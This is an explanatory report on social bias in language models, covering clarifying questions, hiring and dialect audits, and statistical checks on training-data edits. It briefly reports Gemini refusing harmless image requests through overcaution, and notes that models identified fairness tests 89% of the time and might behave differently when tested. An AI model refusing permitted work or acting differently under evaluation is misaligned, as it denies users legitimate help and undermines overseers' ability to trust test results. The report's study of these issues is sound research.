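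### Do models ask the right questions?

Most models rarely ask for missing information unless someone tells them to. In *Don't Guess, Ask Wisely* (2026), two people judged that nearly all of 100 vague requests called for a question, but the model Qwen3.5-27B asked one only about 2% of the time. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026) reports that, on office tasks with missing details, GPT-5.2 asked at least one question in 52% of sessions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 23% and Gemini 3 Flash in none.

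Models can solve far fewer tasks when they lack information they need to ask for. In *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (2026), models solved 86% to 91% of database tasks when they had all the information from the start, but the best model solved only 38% when it had to decide whether to ask. A tool for instruction authors could require the model to ask, as Mishra and Nouri's prompt does, and the model might then ask good questions. *When Search Agents Should Ask* (2026) found that Qwen3.6-Max asked only 0.07 questions per task, but most were good.

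When models do ask questions, they often ask about the wrong thing. *PersonaCUABench* (2026) tested models that operate a computer for simulated users, who sometimes left out requirements. Of the 609 questions the models asked, 24% were about a missing requirement, 53% were about one the user had already stated and 23% were about neither. Attempts that included a question went better than attempts at the same task without one for four models, and worse for five. The worse results were partly due to the simulated users' answers, 78% of which added details that were not in the task and 9% of which contradicted it.

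A question can also be offensive or prejudiced. According to *When the Interviewer Is a Bot* (2026), interviewers in an earlier study worried about harmful or discriminatory phrasing in follow-up questions written by AI. *Ethics and Social Responsibility in AI-Assisted Interviewing* (2026) describes a similar arrangement, in which GPT-4o was prompted only to write follow-up questions based on the person's answers, with no guidance on wording. The interviewers' worry is reasonable, but it doesn't show how often such questions occur.

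### People check less after answering questions

Clarifying questions can also make people less careful. Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (*Is That Clear?*, 2026) asked 180 people to use an AI assistant for everyday decisions, such as choosing a smart lock or planning a trip. For half of them, the assistant first asked two questions about their preferences. Each person saw three prepared answers, two of which broke a stated requirement. For example, the assistant might ask whether someone wanted to install the lock themselves, then follow that preference but suggest a plan that took two weeks when the limit was one.

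People who had answered questions accepted 52% of the faulty answers unchanged, compared with 39% for people who had not. They also spent less time reading, averaging 55 seconds instead of 81. Some of the extra acceptance is reasonable, because answers that followed questions matched people's preferences better, and acceptance of correct answers also rose, from 61% to 76%.

But people were worse at spotting errors in the parts of the plan that the assistant had asked about. They pointed out 23% of the errors there, compared with 37% elsewhere. An instruction author who has just answered a question about gender might similarly overlook a new problem in how the revised instruction treats gender. Nobody has tested this with instruction authors, and the errors in this experiment were broken requirements, not social biases.

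### Too little information, or too much

Asking for missing context helps only if the model can use the answers. *What Prompts Don't Say* (2025) tested 60 plausible requirements across three tasks. Models often guessed requirements that the prompt left out, but inconsistently, and the guesses were more likely to get worse when the developer updated the model. Stating every requirement in one prompt also lowered performance, because the models struggled with long, complex instructions. Mishra and Nouri similarly noticed that GPT-3 used more of the user's answers when it received fewer of them. Answering every question may therefore produce a more complete instruction that the model follows less well.

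*Instruction Boundary* (Ling, Tang and colleagues, 2025) compares complete instructions with ones that leave something out or add something unnecessary. It uses "bias" to mean a model's preference for certain answers, not prejudice against a group. In one part of the study, the right answer was "true" or "false" for half of the questions and "unknown" for the other half. The table shows accuracy on each half for two of the five models.

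| Instruction | GPT-3.5, true or false | GPT-3.5, unknown | Claude 3.7 Sonnet, true or false | Claude 3.7 Sonnet, unknown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 21.5% | 76.0% | 40.1% | 52.3% |
| Examples added | 99.4% | 0.6% | 54.1% | 54.1% |
| Explanation of the options removed | 23.2% | 50.4% | 45.3% | 57.1% |
| Reworded by a language model | 9.2% | 59.4% | 84.1% | 27.7% |

Adding examples raised GPT-3.5's overall accuracy only from 48.8% to 50.0%, but reversed its preference. With the complete instruction, it did much better on questions whose answer was "unknown" than on others, but once examples were added, it almost never got those questions right. A developer who looked only at overall accuracy would have missed this overcorrection. The same change removed the imbalance in Claude.

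Having a language model reword the instruction also had unpredictable effects. It made Claude more accurate overall but gave it a strong preference for "true" or "false", while GPT-3.5 became less accurate on both halves. Any tool that suggests improved wordings could have the same problem. However, these are older models, and the experiment didn't measure how they treat different groups of people.

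### The missing experiment

None of these studies measured whether either safeguard prevents new social biases in data written from the revised instructions. The closest evidence is a small pilot in *BiAxisBias* (2026), which asked three models about five stereotypes. The models rejected all five when asked directly, but chose the stereotyped option in 14 of 15 cases when the question described scenarios. They then rejected the stereotype every time after a follow-up question, whether it was a fixed question or one that another model had written for that answer. The pilot tested models on answering questions rather than asking them, and the researchers chose these five stereotypes because direct and scenario questions gave different results for them.

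A direct test would start with a simple instruction, such as the one about engineers, and a bias to reduce, such as the shortage of women. Researchers would randomly assign instruction authors to one of these groups:

- *No revision:* the authors use the original instruction.
- *Unaided revision:* they rewrite it alone, with as much time as the other groups.
- *Model's questions:* they answer questions from a model, then rewrite it.
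- *Fixed questions:* they answer a standard list of questions, then rewrite it.
- *Own paraphrases:* they write several versions of the original without changing its meaning.
- *Shared paraphrases:* they use versions written by several different people.

The same model would write an equal number of biographies for each group. People who don't know which group a biography came from would record the engineer's gender and untargeted attributes chosen in advance, such as age, nationality and education. The researchers would also search the whole vocabulary for new patterns, as Bowman and colleagues did with sentence pairs.

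The experiment would need many authors, because biographies written from the same instruction resemble one another. Suppose each group produces 1,000 biographies and about 40% of the engineers are over 50. If the biographies were independent, the margin of error for a difference between two groups would be 1.96 × √(2 × 0.4 × 0.6 / 1,000), or 4.3 points. If biographies from the same author's instruction had a correlation of 0.2, the margin would be 9.4 points with 50 authors and 20 biographies each, or 5.8 points with 200 authors and five biographies each.

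To find out whether differences in the data affect a model, the researchers would train copies of one model on each group's biographies, with the same number of training steps and several runs per group. They would then test each copy with many prompts. *To Compare, or Not to Compare* (2026) shows how to do this for social bias by combining three headers, three instructions, three endings and two layouts into 54 versions of every test prompt.

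The main comparison is between authors who answered the model's questions and authors who revised alone, because Arunkumar and colleagues' conjecture is about which kind of revision is less likely to add a bias. If the fixed questions work as well as the model's, the benefit comes from prompting authors to think rather than from the model's choice of questions. The researchers would also have to check that the shortage of women shrinks by a similar amount in both groups, because authors who barely change an instruction are unlikely to add a new bias to it.

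## Audits of released models

Outsiders usually have access only to the finished model, so they audit it by giving it matched cases, such as two copies of a résumé with different names, and comparing its answers. If the copies differ only in the name, a difference in the answers that is larger than chance would explain must come from the name.

An audit usually can't show which training step made the model respond to the name. Developers first train a language model on a huge body of text, often filtered. They then train it further on example answers and on people's choices between answers, a stage called post-training or alignment. A finished product may also add hidden instructions to each user's prompt. Any of these steps could cause a preference, and outsiders rarely have an otherwise identical model that skipped one of them to compare.

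### Overcorrection in pictures and stories

In February 2024, Google stopped its Gemini chatbot from generating pictures of people, about three weeks after launching the feature. Gizmodo (2024) reported that Gemini had produced images of Black Nazi soldiers and Black Vikings, and had apparently refused to generate images of white people.

Raghavan (2024), in *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better*, gave Google's explanation for the feature's errors. Google had tuned it to show a range of people, because someone who asks for football players probably doesn't want them all to have the same ethnicity. But the tuning did not allow for requests where a range would be wrong. The model also became far more cautious than Google intended and refused harmless requests. According to Raghavan, these two faults led the model to "overcompensate in some cases" and to be too conservative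 in others.

Raghavan doesn't say how much of the problem came from training and how much from instructions added to prompts. "Tuning" often means further training, but it can also mean adjusting other parts of a product. The growing caution sounds like a change in the model itself, though its cause isn't given. Added instructions could account for the historical images, since a hidden request to vary people's ethnicity would also apply to a prompt about Vikings. The case is good evidence that a correction can overshoot, because the company says its own correction did, but it is not evidence about data edits in particular.

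Overcorrection is harder to identify in text. Chen, Zhan and colleagues (2025), in *More Women, Same Stereotypes*, asked ten language models to write stories and found that the models overrepresented women across occupations. Correction could have reversed an earlier bias towards men, but showing that would require stories from the same models before any correction.

### Matched résumés

An, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Gender and Racial Biases in Large Language Models*, had GPT-3.5 score about 361,000 invented résumés for entry-level jobs from 0 to 100. They assigned work experience, education and skills at random, along with names that signalled race and gender. Compared with white men, Black women scored 0.38 points higher, white women 0.22 points higher and Black men 0.30 points lower. If an employer hired everyone who scored at least 80, about 35% of applicants, the chance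 of being hired would be 1.7 percentage points higher for Black women than for white men, 1.4 points higher for white women and 1.4 points lower for Black men.

Comparing applicants by race alone would have missed most of this. Black men scored 0.30 points lower than white men, but Black women scored 0.16 points higher than white women, so Black applicants scored only 0.07 points lower than white applicants on average.

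An and colleagues later extended the experiment to GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3 70B. All five models favoured women, and most scored Black men below white men. VoxDev's *AI hiring tools exhibit complex gender and racial biases* (2025), the researchers' own summary, suggests that developers' debiasing may have overcompensated for some biases and introduced others. It also suggests that the training text may overrepresent certain social views. The researchers tested neither explanation.

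The largest preferences appeared when the prompts became more realistic. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) asked models whether to interview candidates, using real résumés with changed names and prompts that included one of four instructions against bias. With short prompts, the gaps between groups were about 2 points or less. When the prompts also included a company's name, location and a description of its culture from its careers page, the gap in interview rates between Black and white candidates grew from 2 to 11 points in Mistral Small 24B and reached 6 to 9 points in GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Whenever realistic details produced a gap, it favoured Black candidates over white ones and women over men.

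Karvonen and Marks suspected that phrases about diversity in Meta's description of its culture caused the gaps, but gaps of a similar size remained after they removed those phrases. The instructions against bias may have contributed, but they can't be the whole cause because the short prompts contained them too. Asking the models to reason before answering removed the gap in one setting, but the gap returned when the prompt told them to accept only the top 10% of candidates. The models' reasoning did not reveal the bias. In one test, changing the name reversed Claude 4 Sonnet's decision on 63 résumés, and its reasoning never mentioned race or gender.

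### Results for 2026 models

Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, tested 14 models on about 6,000 real job advertisements without telling them to avoid bias. The models answered "yes" or "no" when asked whether to invite each candidate to a phone screen. The table compares the oldest model with the four released in 2026. A positive gap favours white candidates or men, and an asterisk marks a gap significant at the 5% level.

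| Model | Released | White minus Black (points) | Men minus women (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | May 2023 | +2.12* | +1.92* |
| Qwen3.5-397B | February 2026 | −1.04* | −0.63* |
| GPT-5.4 mini | March 2026 | −0.14 | +0.11 |
| Gemma 4 31B | March 2026 | −0.67* | −0.18* |
| GLM-5.1 | April 2026 | −1.60* | −0.67* |

Of the 13 models released since 2024, nine favoured Black candidates, by up to 3.0 points, and none significantly favoured white candidates. Ten of the 12 newer models tested for gender favoured women, by up to 5.8 points.

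Gao and colleagues think that changes in alignment reversed the bias, but their evidence is weak. Only one of their models predates the reversal, and OpenAI had already trained it with human feedback. An and colleagues found that GPT-3.5 favoured women when it scored résumés, whereas Gao and colleagues found that it favoured men in yes-or-no decisions. The two audits may have used different versions of GPT-3.5, or the direction of the bias may depend on whether the model is asked for a score or a decision.

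A second 2026 audit found little bias in newer models. *The Audit Decides the Verdict* (Vohra and Ravikiran, 2026) tested Qwen3.5-397B, Kimi K3, Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.6 Terra and Gemini 3.1 Pro on hiring, lending and medical triage. The models rated applicants one at a time, made yes-or-no decisions and ranked groups of four. None of the 36 planned comparisons between white applicants and other groups was significant after correction for the number of tests. In hiring, Black applicants' ratings were 0.047 points higher on a five-point scale, at most a slight preference.

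These results don't rule out the large gaps that Karvonen and Marks found, because Vohra and Ravikiran used short prompts without company details. They also report averages across five models, which can hide a preference in a single model.

Their audit also shows why an obvious test can be uninformative. When four applications differed only in the name, the models ranked them as equal every time. They did the same when the only difference was a hobby or neighbourhood, so the ties are not specific to race. When asked what such a request was for, the models called it a test of fairness or bias 89% of the time. That figure fell to 2% when the researchers hid the comparison among applications of varying quality. So a model might behave differently in a recognisable test than in ordinary use, but this experiment can't establish that, because the applications in the obvious tests were otherwise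 identical and therefore natural to rank as equal.

### Audits that point the other way

In *Before a Human Reads the Name*, Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026) found that men still have an advantage in estimated pay. They made male and female versions of 2,484 résumés and asked five older models to estimate each candidate's salary. Every model gave the male versions a higher average estimate, by 1.0% to 2.8%, whether the prompt described the model as a regular recruiter or a senior expert.

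The versions differed in wording as well as names, with words such as "decisive" in the men's and "empathetic" in the women's. When Keita and colleagues used the same descriptions for both, a male name, title and pronouns still raised the estimate in three of four models acting as a regular recruiter, but in only one of four acting as a senior expert. Where they could detect this effect, it accounted for roughly a third to three-fifths of the gap.

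Gao and colleagues found that GPT-4o mini, one of the models they tested, was 1.85 points more likely to invite women than men to a phone screen, but estimated higher salaries for men. These results are compatible, because a model can favour women when selecting candidates and still reproduce the lower pay that women often receive. A developer could conclude that the model had overcorrected if they tested only selection, or that it needed more correction if they tested only pay.

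Résumé-search software can behave differently again. *Gender, Race, and Intersectional Bias in Resume Screening via Language Model Retrieval* (2024) describes an audit of models that rank résumés by their similarity to a job description. According to a summary by Brookings, the results favored white names in 85.1% of tests and Black names in 8.6%. These percentages don't measure the size of the advantage. *Fairness Is Not Enough* (2025) compares résumés with and without names and reports effects that varied with the model, the type of résumé and the combination of race and gender.

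### Bias that direct questions miss

Models can also pass standard bias tests while retaining stereotypes. In *Explicitly unbiased large language models still form biased associations*, Bai, Wang and colleagues (2025) gave GPT-4 ambiguous questions from BBQ, the test that Paraschou and colleagues used. In 98% of cases, the model correctly answered that there was not enough information. But when they asked it to attach "black" or "white" to each of 16 words, it attached "white" to all eight pleasant words and "black" to all eight unpleasant ones.

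Bai and colleagues tested eight models for 21 stereotypes and found stereotyped associations for 19 of them. They also found biased decisions, such as GPT-4 being more likely to recommend a Black candidate for a secretarial job and a white candidate for an executive one. All eight models had received training with human feedback, so the results show that bias is present after that training, but not whether the training increased it.

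Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues (2024), in *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect*, tested models for prejudice without mentioning race. They gave the models texts in African American English (one begins "I be so happy when I wake up") and in standard American English (its counterpart begins "I am so happy when I wake up"), then asked about the writers. In hypothetical trials where the text was the only evidence, the models convicted 68.7% of the speakers of African American English and 62.1% of the speakers of standard American English.

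Hofmann and colleagues studied the effect of human feedback by comparing GPT-3, which was trained without it, with GPT-3.5. They rated the adjectives the models associated with African Americans on a scale from −2 (very negative) to +2 (very positive). When the models were asked directly, the score rose from 0.22 for GPT-3 to 1.05 for GPT-3.5. The score for adjectives associated with African American English barely changed, from −1.15 to −1.03. The gap between open and hidden stereotypes widened because the open ones improved, so the result is evidence that an old bias remained, not that training created a new one. GPT-3.5 may also differ from GPT-3 in other ways.

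In *Aligned but Blind*, Sun, Mao and colleagues (2025) made a closer comparison, between two versions of Llama 3 70B that shared the same initial training, only one of which had gone through post-training. They tested explicit bias by asking whether each model agreed with statements linking "black" to negative traits, guilt or weapons, and implicit bias by asking it to match words for these things with "black" or "white".

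| Test | Before post-training | After post-training | Score without bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit: agrees with the negative link | 49.6% | 8.1% | 0% |
| Implicit: matches the negative word with "black" | 64.1% | 91.4% | 50% |

Of these three works, only *Aligned but Blind* shows that post-training made a measured bias worse. It does not show which part of post-training was responsible, or whether the cause was a data edit. It also covers only one family of models.

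The increase may have more to do with colour than with race. The aligned model's score was almost the same, at 93.6%, when the prompt made clear that "black" and "white" were colours. When Sun and colleagues replaced the words with names such as "DeShawn" and "Jake", the model scored 38.5%, so it matched the negative words with the Black names less often than chance. They count the colour result as bias because a reader could take the association as racial. They argue that post-training taught the model to avoid racial stereotypes when it recognises a question about race, but also made it less likely to interpret ambiguous words as racial.

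They tested this explanation on the smaller Llama 3 8B by training it on 431 pairs of prompts and answers. The prompts used "black" and "white" ambiguously, and the answers treated the words as referring to race. The implicit score fell from 97.3% to about 42%. When they trained only the model's early layers, agreement with the explicit statements also fell, from 61.1% to 11.5%. This training is a data edit, and the results suggest that drawing attention to race can sometimes reduce bias more than avoiding the subject. But the follow-up tests covered only race, so they don't show whether bias changed on gender, age or other attributes.

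### Tests of political slant

Developers' own audits can have the same limitation. OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) presents a test of whether ChatGPT's answers are politically slanted. In a summary reproduced by the Civic Tech Field Guide, OpenAI reports that its GPT-5 models reduced this bias by 30% compared with earlier models. Anthropic has reported a political test for each of its models since February 2025. Its "Paired Prompts" method compares a model's responses to requests from opposing political perspectives. Anthropic also trains its Claude models to be even-handed.

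Neither score measures whether correcting political bias changed a model's other biases. A model could become 30% less politically slanted while its treatment of women or older people improved, worsened or stayed the same.

### What could have caused the preferences?

Hidden prompts could plausibly explain Gemini's historical images, but they are unlikely to explain most of the résumé results, because the auditors wrote their own instructions and sent them to the models without going through a consumer chatbot. Gao and colleagues found the strongest preference for Black candidates in Llama 3.1 8B, which anyone can download and run without a company's hidden instructions.

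Some of the biases were probably present before post-training. This is the most natural explanation for the dialect results, since web text contains many hostile stereotypes and the models' hidden stereotypes changed little between GPT-3 and GPT-3.5. It could also explain some of the preference for women and Black candidates, if the training text often recommends hiring them. The résumé audits can't rule this out because none of them compared a model with a version that had not gone through post-training.

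Post-training may well be the cause when models from different companies share a preference that runs against older patterns of discrimination. Companies use similar methods to discourage prejudice, and *Aligned but Blind* shows that post-training can change a bias substantially. But the companies also train on much of the same web text, so agreement between their models doesn't prove that post-training is the cause.

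Data edits could have contributed to these preferences through filters on the original text or through examples added in post-training. The audits don't isolate the effect of any such edit, so they can't show that one caused a preference. A developer could narrow down the cause by running the same résumé test on copies of the model saved after each training stage. The developer could then repeat the stage where the preference appeared, leaving out the suspected edit.

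## How a data edit is checked before the model is used

A developer can test a data edit directly because they still have the data from before it, while outside auditors have to guess which training step caused a preference. In a thorough check, the developer records what the edit changed, trains models with and without it, compares them on more than the targeted bias, then repairs any harm and tests again.

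### Recording what changed

The developer starts by counting how many items the edit removed, rewrote or reweighted for each group, and measuring each group's share of the data before and after. Both measures are needed because a filter can remove one group at a much higher rate than others and still barely change its share, as the C4 word list did with mentions of women. The counts should also cover combinations of attributes, because separate totals can hide a change in how often the attributes appear together, as in the invented biographies. Counting is fast, and OpenAI needed only a few minutes to count keywords in hundreds of millions of captions.

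If the edit rewrites items, someone also has to check a random sample by hand. If all the edits in a sample of 59 are good, the checker can conclude with 95% confidence that fewer than 5% of all the edits are bad, because at a 5% rate the chance of finding no bad ones would be slightly less than 5% (0.95⁵⁹ = 0.048). That may not be strict enough, since a 5% rate of bad edits lowered worst-group accuracy by 30 points in one of Alavi's tests with bird photographs. Ruling out a 1% rate takes a sample of 299 with no bad edits.

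These records describe only the data, and a small change in the data can accompany a large change in the model, as happened with OpenAI's pictures of CEOs. The counts also miss any attribute that nobody labelled, and they can be wrong if a program guessed the labels.

### Training a twin, or a small pair

Next, the developer trains an otherwise identical model on the unedited data. If the edit removed items, the developer also trains a third model on the original data with the same number of items removed at random. Each version needs several training runs.

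When full training is too expensive, the obvious substitute is to train a pair of small models, one with the edit and one without. Training cost is roughly proportional to model size times the amount of data, so a model a tenth of the size, trained on a tenth of the data, costs about 1% as much. Training three small models with the edit and three without would add about 6% to the cost of the full model.

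Comparing two small models, one trained with the edit and one without, can exaggerate the harm. Khani and Liang found that the effect of removing a feature shrank as they added training data, and Parmar and colleagues found that instruction bias inflated scores less in larger models. But a small model may also fail to learn a pattern that a large one will learn, and the comparison will then miss the harm. Training pairs of two or three sizes helps. If the edit lowers accuracy for older people by 8 points in the smallest models, 5 in the next size and 3 in the largest, the harm is probably fading with scale, although the trend may not continue up to the full model.

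OpenAI's twin models were also substitutes, since they were copies of GLIDE rather than DALL·E 2, but OpenAI still used them to find a bias it could correct.

An option that takes less computing is to train one copy of a finished model further on edited data and another on unedited data. Comparing the copies can show what added examples teach a model, but it is a poor test of a filter because both copies have already learned from the kind of material the filter removes.

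### Testing more than the target

The developer then runs the same tests on the models. These tests should cover the targeted attribute, every other attribute the developer cares about, and combinations of attributes. The developer should score clear and ambiguous questions separately, because pooling them would have hidden the decline on physical appearance that Paraschou and colleagues found.

To catch overcorrection, the developer should record the direction of each gap as well as its size. It also helps to test the model on both real texts about different groups and matched texts that differ only in the group mentioned.

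These tests can still miss a bias that appears only in realistic use, like the large hiring gaps that Karvonen and Marks found.

### Counting the answers that changed

Paraschou and colleagues compared their models before and after training with McNemar's test, which the psychologist Quinn McNemar published in 1947. It also works for twins that answer the same questions. The test ignores every question on which both models are right or both are wrong. It compares *b*, the number of answers that became right, with *c*, the number that became wrong:

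(b − c)² / (b + c)

If the edit makes no difference, about as many answers should become right as become wrong. Suppose 40 became right and 70 became wrong. The test statistic is (70 − 40)² / (70 + 40) = 8.2. Chance alone would produce a value at least this large about 0.4% of the time (p ≈ 0.004), which is well below the usual threshold of 0.05.

The total number of changed answers matters as much as the net loss. If 300 answers became right and 330 became wrong, the model also has 30 fewer right answers, but the result is only 900 / 630 = 1.4, with a p-value of about 0.23. With this many changes, a net loss of 30 could easily happen by chance.

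The formula is unreliable when few answers change, so for fewer than ten changes Paraschou and colleagues calculated the probability exactly, treating each change like a coin toss. With five changes, the p-value would be 2 × 0.5⁵ ≈ 0.06 even if all five answers became wrong.

A significant result shows that two particular models differ, but not that the edit caused the difference, because two models trained on the same data with different random choices might also differ significantly. The developer should therefore also compare two unedited models with each other. If they differ as much as the edited and unedited models do, the test provides no evidence against the edit. McNemar's test also assumes that the questions are independent. If a test set repeats one story with 20 different names, it contains less information than 20 different stories would, and the p-values will be too low.

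### False alarms from many tests

Testing nine untargeted attributes, in clear and ambiguous questions, on three models requires 54 tests. If the edit had changed nothing, about 54 × 0.05 = 2.7 of them would be significant at the 5% level, and about half of those would look like harm. If the tests were independent, the chance of at least one false alarm would be 1 − 0.95⁵⁴, or 94%. Testing all 36 pairs of attributes in the same way would add 216 tests and about 11 more false alarms.

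There are several standard corrections:

| Correction | Rule for 54 tests | What it limits to 5% |
|---|---|---|
| Bonferroni | Flag a result if its p-value is no more than 0.05 / 54 = 0.0009 | The chance of even one false alarm |
| Holm | Compare the smallest p-value with 0.05 / 54, the next with 0.05 / 53 and so on, and stop at the first that is too large | The same chance, but it flags at least as many results as Bonferroni |
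| Benjamini–Hochberg | Rank the p-values from the smallest, find the last rank *k* where the p-value is no more than 0.05 × *k* / 54, and flag everything up to it | The expected share of false alarms among the flagged results |

Paraschou and colleagues ran 54 such tests at the ordinary thresholds. Of these, 46 were significant at the 5% level, far more than chance would produce, and five of the 46 were declines. The three declines on physical appearance had p-values below 0.001 and would remain significant after Holm's correction. Llama's decline on sexual orientation (p between 0.001 and 0.01) would remain significant after the Benjamini–Hochberg correction. Its decline on disability (p between 0.01 and 0.05) is borderline.

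The decline on sexual orientation remains significant after the Benjamini–Hochberg correction partly because so many other results were highly significant improvements. This is a weakness of the method for a safety check, since many genuine improvements make it easier for a doubtful decline to count as significant.

### Missing harm in small groups

A strict correction for multiple tests reduces false alarms but makes real harm harder to detect, especially in groups with few test items. Suppose an edit changes 10% of answers from right to wrong and 3% from wrong to right, a net loss of 7 percentage points. The test used by Chand and colleagues had 976 items on race and 78 on religion. On the race items, about 98 answers would get worse and 29 better, which is very strong evidence of harm. On the religion items, about eight would get worse and two better, and the exact p-value would be 0.11.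 To have an 80% chance of detecting this harm, the developer would need about 210 items at the ordinary significance threshold and about 450 at the Bonferroni threshold for 54 tests.

The most reliable solution is to write more test items about small groups before the check begins. A developer can also test in two stages, using the ordinary threshold to find possible harm and then repeating only the tests that found it, with new items. If five of the 54 tests show possible harm, the Bonferroni threshold in the second stage is 0.05 / 5 = 0.01 instead of 0.0009. The items have to be new because reusing the old ones would repeat any chance errors from the first stage.

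Reporting a range for the possible harm is also more useful than calling a result "not significant". In the example with 78 items, the model got six fewer answers right, a loss of 7.7 points, and the 95% range runs from a loss of about 15 points to no loss. A developer who had decided in advance that a loss of more than 5 points was unacceptable couldn't call this edit safe.

### Searching for biases nobody has named

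All these tests start from a list of attributes. To find patterns not on the list, the developer can search the data before and after the edit.

One method is to train a model on only part of each item, as Bowman and colleagues did with the second sentence of each pair. A developer could do the same with photographs by blacking out the bird. The method misses patterns that involve both parts, such as the SNLI shortcut based on words that the second sentence repeats from the first.

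Another method is to test every word for a link with the answer. Suppose half the reviews in a collection are positive, and a word occurs in 200 reviews, 130 of them positive. Chance alone would give about 100, with a standard deviation of √(200 × 0.5 × 0.5) = 7.1, so 130 is 4.2 standard deviations too high. That would be very strong evidence for a word chosen in advance, but with a vocabulary of 10,000 words, Bonferroni's correction raises the threshold to about 4.6, so the test would not flag the word. If the word occurred in 300 reviews and 65% were still positive, it would score 5.2 and be flagged. Testing single words also misses imbalances in word pairs, where Serrano and colleagues found new ones after reweighting.

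A developer can also work backwards from a model's mistakes to find groups it serves badly. Alavi's procedure for images does this without group labels:

1. It collects pictures that the model gets wrong or is unsure about, and others that it classifies correctly and confidently.
2. An AI model writes captions for both sets. Another model turns the differences into guesses about the cause, such as a water background.
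3. The procedure edits the suspected feature and measures how much the model's confidence changes.
4. It compares this change with the effect of a placebo edit, such as replacing one water background with another, and applies Holm's correction.

The placebo is necessary because the procedure selected pictures that were unusually easy or hard, and almost any large edit can affect the model's confidence in such pictures.

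Alavi tested parts of this procedure on planted shortcuts. In simulations with three or five shortcuts, and with edits for every shortcut available from the start, sorting the edits by how much they changed the model's output ranked the shortcuts correctly by strength 94% to 98% of the time. With real images and a ready-made library of exact edits, the procedure used the model's mistakes to pick the right edits. When an image generator had to make the edits, training on them worked better than ordinary training on five of six datasets, but less well than training on exact edits.

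Alavi also derives an upper limit on a model's error rate when someone changes the features covered by the edits. It assumes that the checker is equally likely to accept a good edit to any picture. Leaving aside allowances for sampling error, the limit is:

error rate on ordinary inputs + share of answers that change after an edit / (1 − highest plausible share of bad edits)

If the error rate is 4%, the edits change 6% of answers, and at most 10% of edits are bad, the limit is 4% + 6% / 0.9 = 10.7%. If the developer tests one kind of edit and uses 5,000 examples for each of the first two measurements, the allowances raise the limit to about 15%. The limit does not cover shortcuts that nobody thought to edit, or cases where several features change at once.

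### Tools that describe preference data

Preference pairs are harder to search because the two answers usually differ in many ways at once. *Inverse Constitutional AI* (2024) presents a tool that turns people's choices between answers into written principles, which a developer can read for signs of bias. Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026), in *What's in My Human Feedback?*, describe a more statistical method:

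1. A program represents the meaning of each answer as a list of numbers and subtracts one answer's list from the other's.
2. A sparse autoencoder, a small network that describes each item using a few features from a fixed set, learns 32 ways in which answers differ. About four apply to any one pair.
3. A language model reads five pairs in which a feature is strong and describes it in words, such as "uses emojis". Another model applies the description to 300 new pairs, and the method keeps the feature only if the results match it better than chance.
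4. A statistical model estimates how much each feature changes an answer's chance of being preferred, after allowing for length.

The researchers applied this to seven datasets. In data from LMArena, a site where people compare chatbots, refusing a request lowered an answer's chance of winning by 31 points, and people often chose a toxic answer instead. In another dataset, Community Alignment, emphasising sustainability lowered the chance by 34 points, a bias few developers would have thought to test for. People probably rejected these answers because sustainability was irrelevant to the questions, but a model trained on their choices might learn to avoid the subject even when it matters.

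A developer could run the tool on preference data before and after an edit and compare the results. The comparison might show, for example, that pairs added to reduce gender bias mostly reward the model for declining to answer.

It is less clear how many patterns the tool misses. When predicting people's choices, its features achieved on average 67% of the improvement over guessing achieved by a full reward model, which is trained to predict which answer people prefer. When people had explained their choices in writing, 60.4% of the explanations matched at least one of the answer pair's active features, compared with 33.3% for randomly chosen inactive ones. The tool also found more than 1.5 times as many significant preferences as *Inverse Constitutional AI*. But none of these comparisons tested whether the tool finds a known pattern planted in the data.

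Movva and colleagues' tool seems to leave a lot out. When they raised the number of features from 32 to 128 on the Community Alignment dataset, the number of distinct features with reliable descriptions rose from 24 to 72. *From Weights to Words* (Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas, 2026) describes a similar tool, which named 15 ways in which chatbot answers differ. These covered only about 6% of the variation between answers, compared with 14% to 17% when the tool was applied to films, wines and moral dilemmas. A new bias could be hidden in the remaining variation, though much of it may have no effect on people's choices.

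A developer could easily test the tool by planting a pattern in the data. They could add a harmless remark about the weather to the preferred answer in 1%, 2% and 5% of pairs, and see how common the remark has to be before the tool lists it.

### Repairing and testing again

If the check finds harm, the developer can restore some of the removed items, change how the training items are weighted, or correct for the harmed attribute and the original target together. Each repair is a new data edit, so it needs the full set of tests, not just the one that failed. OpenAI retested its reweighted model on the prompts where it had already found bias, which shows that the repair worked on those prompts but not whether it did harm elsewhere.

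Movva and colleagues ran a broader retest. They reversed the recorded choice in up to 1,000 LMArena pairs where people had most clearly preferred an unsafe answer to a refusal, then trained a reward model on the edited data. Its accuracy rose from 8.9% to 46.2% on a safety test where guessing would score 25%. Its results on other skills, such as mathematics and following instructions, did not change significantly. The retest did not cover how the model treats different social groups.

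Repeated repairs also raise the chance that a harmful edit passes the tests by luck. Suppose that chance is 20% each time, and a developer tries five repairs that don't work. If the results are independent, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.8⁵, or 67%. Developers can solve this by setting aside some test items and using them only once, on the final version.

### What laws and standards require

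European law does not explicitly require developers to test whether a data edit has introduced bias. Article 10 of the EU AI Act requires developers of high-risk systems, such as recruitment software, to examine their training, validation and testing data for biases that are likely to affect health, safety or fundamental rights, or to cause illegal discrimination. They must also take appropriate measures to detect, prevent and mitigate these biases. The article covers data preparation such as labelling and cleaning, so it also applies to data edits. It arguably implies a second examination after an edit, because the model learns from the edited data. But it does not mention comparing the model with one trained on the unedited data.

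According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, these rules do not take effect until 2 December 2027 for high-risk uses listed in the Act and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Official European standards could specify which tests developers should run. By October 2026, only one of the standards planned for high-risk systems had been published, and it covers quality management.

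A check on untargeted attributes may also need sensitive data, such as people's ethnicity, religion or health. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amends the AI Act, allows developers and users of all kinds of AI systems to process such data when strictly necessary to detect and correct certain biases. They must delete the data once they have corrected the bias or the permitted storage period ends, whichever comes first. A developer who deletes the data as soon as the targeted gap closes may therefore be unable to check for side effects. The regulation does not require bias detection and correction for systems that are not high-risk.

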